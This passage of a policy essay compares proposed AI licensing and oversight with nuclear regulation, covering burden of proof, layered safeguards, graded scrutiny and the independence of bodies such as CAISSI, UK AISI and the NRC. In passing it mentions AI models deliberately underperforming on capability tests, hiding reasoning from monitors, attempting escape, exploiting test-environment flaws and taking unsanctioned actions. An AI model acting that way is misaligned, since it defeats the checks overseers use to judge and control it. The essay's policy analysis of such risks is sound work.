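Placing the burden of proof on the developer matters most when the evidence is unclear. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, with restrictions. That uncertainty would have been enough to delay the release if OpenAI had needed a licence, but a regulator that had to prove danger could not have stopped it on the same evidence.

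OpenAI has sometimes accepted this burden voluntarily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026 while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it.

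On 30 November 2026, the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed similar rules for developers in general. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Amodei's outline for a law included risk assessments before training or internal use, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* noted that Amodei described these measures as a minimum.

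OpenAI's plan and Amodei's differ mainly in who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement between companies and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would let public agencies or licensed outsiders decide. His plan is closer to nuclear licensing and more likely to hold up in a close race, because each company would then have a reason to interpret its own evidence generously.

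AI developers should bear the burden of proof, but in its British form. Before its largest training runs, before wide internal use and before release, a developer should have to submit an argument that it looked for the main dangers, took every reasonable precaution, and has a plan to stop if an assumption fails. Developers can meet this standard, but a rule that required them to prove with tests alone that catastrophe is less likely than one in a million would ban every frontier model.

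AI licensing could be introduced in stages, as drug approval was. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA's powers grew over decades, from removing bad products in 1906 to reviewing new drugs in the 1930s. Under the 1938 law, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Congress didn't require the agency's approval before a sale until 1962. An AI regulator could start with a fixed period in which to object, then require approval for the most dangerous models once it had more experience. Starting gradually is riskier for AI than it was for drugs, because a first AI disaster might be too large to learn from.

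### Layered safeguards

Defence in depth transfers more easily, since it doesn't require calculating the total risk. OpenAI now organises its protections in four layers and says the Hugging Face breach showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. During training it depends mainly on restricted environments and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

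Safety layers such as testing and monitoring are hard to keep independent. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may miss the same problems. A model that hides its reasoning would weaken both the tests and the monitoring, much as one flood disabled several systems at Fukushima.

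Regulators should ask what single failure could defeat more than one layer of protection. They could also require at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on a model's judgement or cooperation, such as hardware with no connection to outside networks. Both demands would be practical even without a licensing system.

### Graded scrutiny

Nuclear regulators adjust their requirements to the type of reactor. A university's research reactor may have less than a hundredth of the power of a commercial one, and US law requires the NRC to regulate research reactors as lightly as safety allows. AI developers have adopted a similar principle. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "high" capability, and also during development for those with "critical" capability.

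In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls such thresholds "tripwires" and suggests pairing each with the hardest realistic test of the capability. For example, a test could check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such tests would be expensive, but cheaper ones could come first, and a model that clearly failed the cheaper tests might not need the expensive one.

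Graded scrutiny is worth adopting because it would spare ordinary models a slow review and save scarce experts for the few models that need them. It fails if a model deliberately underperforms on the test that decides its category, so developers should apply the stricter rules when the result is close to the threshold or the model shows signs of recognising the test.

### Numerical risk targets

A target for the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe would be premature. The NRC didn't adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, after decades of reactor operation and more than ten years of work on risk assessment. An AI developer that had to report such a number today could get almost any answer by changing its assumptions, and a false estimate might do more harm than admitting that nobody knows the probability.

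OpenAI's proposed thresholds instead rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity measures capability, so it could help decide which models need a safety case, but it doesn't show whether any of them is safe. Diario TI reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

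Numerical requirements are more useful for individual safeguards. A regulator could set the share of deliberate escape attempts that a monitor must catch, or the time a company may take to respond. Red teams can measure both with a few thousand trials, because missed attempts and slow responses are more common than catastrophes.

OpenAI already has one such standard. Help Net Security reported in August that staff who received an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI ended the training run of 20 September about two and a half hours after the alert. It may have restricted the agent sooner, but if it didn't, it missed its own limit by roughly two hours. No regulator had the authority to require an explanation before the next run.

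## The overseer's independence, expertise and authority

A regulator with the authority to demand an explanation from a company might never ask for one, because its officials are too close to the company or wouldn't understand the answer. Japan licensed and inspected its reactors before 2011, much as the United States did, yet the Fukushima plant had little protection against a tsunami of a size its owner had calculated was possible.

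### Promoter and regulator in one agency

In 1954, Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the conflicting jobs of helping private companies develop nuclear power and making sure their reactors were safe. In the early 1970s, the AEC ordered two large studies of reactor safety, one of which was Rasmussen's assessment of accident risks. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes the studies as part of an effort to restore public confidence in civilian nuclear power. The AEC's need for reassuring results made it poorly placed to judge how dangerous the reactors were.

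A dispute over emergency cooling showed the problem more clearly. During tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency water failed to reach the core of a small model reactor. The commission issued interim cooling rules and held public hearings on them from January 1972. Scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules, and some said their superiors had discouraged them from speaking up. The commission then tightened the rules and set the temperature limit that American plants still must meet.

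In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and divided its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and research and promotion went to a body that became part of the Energy Department two years later. Safety officials now had their own leaders and budget, but most of them had done the same job at the AEC. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the split and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The accident may have changed the NRC's habits more than the split did.

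### Japan before Fukushima

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. In 2008 TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. The plant's defences were designed for less than 6 metres. TEPCO did not report the calculation to the agency until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about 14 metres struck the plant.

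A parliamentary inquiry led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist, concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami rising above the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The inquiry described the relationship between them as regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. For example, officials had decided that plant owners needn't plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked the owners to write the justification.

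The inquiry called the regulators' independence "a mockery" and said they also lacked expertise. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had told American plants to prepare for losing large areas of a site to fire or explosion. Japanese officials learned of these measures but didn't pass them on to TEPCO. The inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

A captured regulator doesn't make an accident inevitable. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi and was closer to the centre of the earthquake, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. Weak oversight left safety to each company's judgement, and Onagawa's owner showed much better judgement. The state AI laws similarly leave safety to each developer's judgement.

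Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, outside the industry ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it couldn't rule out an active fault beneath Tsuruga 2. Its predecessor would probably have found that decision harder to make, although the safety rules had also become stricter by then.

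### A year at the US testing centre

CAISSI has a mild form of the AEC's conflict because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by NIST, the standards institute that contains the centre, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial systems. NIST says the research concerns both "harnessing and securing" those systems. The conflict does less damage than it did at the AEC because CAISSI can't license anything, but it still matters because the government relies on the centre for facts about what the models can do.

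The centre had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, repeated a Washington Post report that the White House had removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The accounts differ on who made the decision, but no law required anyone to justify it.

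His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

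The centre also has a small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted about $15 million for this year, because it included half of a two-year government loan, and put the British institute's budget at almost six times that. Both estimates imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The NRC spends more than $900 million a year.

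### The halt in publication

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the June order to stop publishing model reviews, according to Gizmodo. Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, gave the commerce secretary until 1 September to justify the halt, the changes of director and the removal of documents about the testing agreements from the centre's website (Khanna, 2026).

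The halt was never complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July. Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. On the 32-step simulated network that Mythos Preview had taken over in April, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished once in ten attempts.

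The Associated Press's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad. CAISI's staff could evidently still do detailed work, and the centre still writes guidance, including a publication listed by NIST on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But its reports include scores for American models only as a comparison for the Chinese ones, and its assessments of Chinese models have become narrower. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. Khanna complained that it no longer published such results, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject.

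### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made its AI decisions.

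In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but the two reports have different sources, who agree on the main point.

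Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that displease the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Others argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of June support the argument for closeness. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to suspend two of them, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the tests apparently had little influence. The Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and others with access to the president fought over the outcome. Testers with an office near the decision-makers might at least have been heard.

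However, the White House was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. When the testers' superiors are involved in a dispute, outsiders need a way to check the evidence. An adviser can work closely with a president and still be credible if the advice becomes public, as economic forecasts often do. CAISI moved closer to the White House while most of its findings on American models remained secret, and the combination is more worrying than either alone.

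One of the two supervisors has since changed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported in November that Cairncross was preparing to leave. Davies was ineligible to serve as acting director while the Senate considered her nomination. Jay Clayton is filling the role in the meantime, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

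Clayton is also the director of national intelligence and chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). If the CAISSI officials report to the cyber director's office and not to Cairncross personally, they now report to the head of the intelligence agencies. No public account has confirmed this reporting line. No permanent director of CAISSI had been announced by the start of December.

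### The British institute

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI but more than three times the staff, so comparing them gives some idea of what money and political support can achieve. Transformer found that OpenAI's technical document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI can do this work, as it showed with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Some of its findings may now be classified, or the companies may have left them out, but the difference in resources probably explains part of the gap.

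The British institute is also close to politicians. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tries to attract AI companies to Britain. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Yet it still publishes unflattering results, including the unsanctioned actions in its July test runs.

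This suggests that closeness to government doesn't by itself stop testers from reporting bad results. But most of the models come from American companies, so a bad result causes less trouble for British ministers than for American officials. A finding that threatened a large investment in Britain would be a stronger test of the institute's independence. Without a statute, a future government could also cut the institute's budget or order it to stop publishing.

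### The state agencies

The agencies that receive developers' reports under the state laws have a firmer legal basis but no comparable group of model testers. Their existing skills differ considerably.

California's Office of Emergency Services is used to handling urgent reports and runs the state's cybersecurity centre, so it can probably judge whether an intrusion threatens a hospital or a power company. It would have more trouble judging a developer's claim that an agent had exploited a flaw in its test environment but was not trying to deceive anyone, although whether SB 53 applies depends on that distinction.

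New York chose a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, whose examiners are used to companies that know their own products better than any official does. The department has licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015. In January 2023, the exchange Coinbase agreed to pay it a $50 million penalty after investigators found a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions. An examiner wouldn't need to know how to build a model to ask an AI developer similar questions about alerts from its agents. But examiners have routine access to a financial company's records, and the RAISE Act doesn't give the new AI office an equivalent right to inspect a developer.

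Illinois's agency has the advantage of experience in nuclear oversight. It absorbed the state's Department of Nuclear Safety in 2003 and still employs people who monitor Illinois's 11 power reactors. They know how to follow up a minor fault and work alongside a federal regulator, though they can't evaluate a language model.

| Overseer | Legal basis | Power over developers | Money | Technical staff |
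|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No statute of its own | None | About $10 million a year, plus a loan | A small group of model testers |
| UK AISI | No statute of its own | None | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | More than three times CAISSI's staff |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | State budget | Emergency and cybersecurity staff |
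| New York's new office | RAISE Act, from 2027 | Receives reports and can make reporting rules | Fees from large developers | Can draw on a department of financial and cybersecurity examiners |
| Illinois's emergency agency | SB 315, from 2027 | Receives reports and, from 2028, audit summaries and redacted audit reports | Partly fees from large developers | Emergency and nuclear safety staff |
| NRC | Federal laws of 1954 and 1974 | Can inspect plants and refuse or suspend a licence | More than $900 million a year, mostly from fees | Reactor engineers and resident inspectors |

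No AI body in the table combines the testers' expertise with a regulator's authority. The simplest remedy would be for states to send difficult reports to CAISI or UK AISI for analysis. SB 53 already lets California pass reports to the federal government, but a state has little reason to share them if it may never learn the result. A written agreement could require the testers to reply and let the state publish a summary.

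### What a statute adds

A statute would make it harder for a new administration to abolish the testing centre or change its purpose. Only Congress can close the NRC. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By contrast, the Commerce Department could rename its centre twice and replace its leaders without a vote in Congress.

Legal authority can also include a right to information. NRC inspectors can see a plant's logs without the owner's consent, so they can ask awkward questions without risking their access. A testing centre that depends on companies' consent has to consider whether a harsh report will make the next company less willing to cooperate.

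Protected funding is harder to create. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. The fees therefore save taxpayers money but don't fully protect the agency from cuts. A law that fixed a testing centre's fees for several years and let it keep the money would protect its funding better, but would also make a wasteful centre harder to discipline.

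The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate vote. Transformer reported that another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. As FedScoop and Transformer describe them, neither bill would let the centre demand a model from a developer.

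Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the State, Defense or Energy Department. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with secret research. But it also inherited the AEC's promotional role and has agreements with AI companies to build computing systems, so the move would replace one conflict of interest with another. An independent commission would avoid this, but it would take longer to set up and might struggle to hire because it would compete with CAISSI, UK AISI and the developers for the same people.

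### The NRC since 2025

President Trump has weakened the NRC's independence even though it has nearly every protection that reformers want for an AI agency. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their important rules to the White House for review. His May order, which set the 18-month limit on licensing decisions, also required the commission to reconsider its basic assumptions about radiation.

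In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. The 1974 law lets a president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had let Trump remove members of two other agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

E&E News reported that July that an official from Trump's Department of Government Efficiency had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. Another May 2025 order gave the Energy Department a larger role in approving test reactors outside the NRC's licensing system. This change partly reverses the 1974 split, because a department that promotes nuclear power also decides whether some of the new reactors are safe enough to run.

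Oklo's history shows why an overseer's independence might matter. The company designs small reactors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI chaired its board until April 2025. In January 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's first application because it lacked essential safety information. In August 2025 the Energy Department chose Oklo for its new test programme. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had been on Oklo's board before he took office. The department also chose about ten other companies, and Oklo may have improved its designs, so the sequence doesn't show favouritism. But it raises a question about favouritism that an independent regulator would not have faced.

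### Faster licensing and AI's demand for power

Part of the pressure for faster approvals comes from AI's demand for power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, so that its owner could restart it to power Microsoft's data centres. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a forecast that data centres' demand for power will grow by 160 percent by 2030.

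There are good reasons to review reactors faster that have little to do with AI. Delay keeps coal and gas plants running, and their pollution kills people every year. In 2024 Congress, with support from both parties, told the NRC to work more efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the 27 they had originally expected. A regulator can save time without being careless by improving its staffing and settling questions with the applicant early.

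*Fission for Algorithms*, which Guerra and Khlaaf wrote for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, attacks how this is happening. They object to pressure on two established principles. One is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. The other is the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, which Devanney blames for the cost of nuclear power. They argue that neither has a well-tested replacement, and that political claims about an AI race with other countries will distort the weighing of costs and benefits.

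Guerra and Khlaaf also warn of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the reactor companies that will supply them. They criticise plans to draft licensing documents with language models. Writing a safety argument forces engineers to understand their plant, and a company could lose that benefit if a model wrote the argument, even if it contained no errors.

Scientists disagree about the risk from low doses of radiation. In 2006, the US National Academies supported the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, a year after two French academies questioned it. An expert regulator could reasonably change its rules after reviewing the evidence. But if the president orders the review, sets the deadline and can dismiss the commissioners, the public can't easily tell whether the commissioners based their decision on the evidence or yielded to pressure.

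AI's demand for electricity is a weaker argument for licensing reform. Guerra and Khlaaf say that AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Deciding on Vogtle 3's licence within 18 months would have saved at most two and a half of the 15 years between application and operation. Licensing reform may help reactors in the 2030s, but it can do little for data centres that need electricity in 2028, apart from speeding up restarts.

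It is too early to say whether reactors have become less safe. Accidents are rare, most of the new designs aren't running, and many of the NRC's experienced engineers and inspectors still work there. The statute has at least made pressure on the NRC easier to see. Commissioners' votes are public, the agency generally has to publish proposed rules and consider comments, and people harmed by a decision can ask a court to overturn it. At CAISSI, officials could stop the reports on American models without publishing an order or giving a reason.

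A law for an AI testing centre should therefore assume that some future president will want to control it. The law could set a deadline for publishing an unclassified summary of each evaluation and require the centre to report to Congress whenever an official outside the centre asked for a change. It could also give the director a fixed term that overlapped two administrations. These rules would leave a record that Congress, the courts and the states could use, though they wouldn't stop a determined president.
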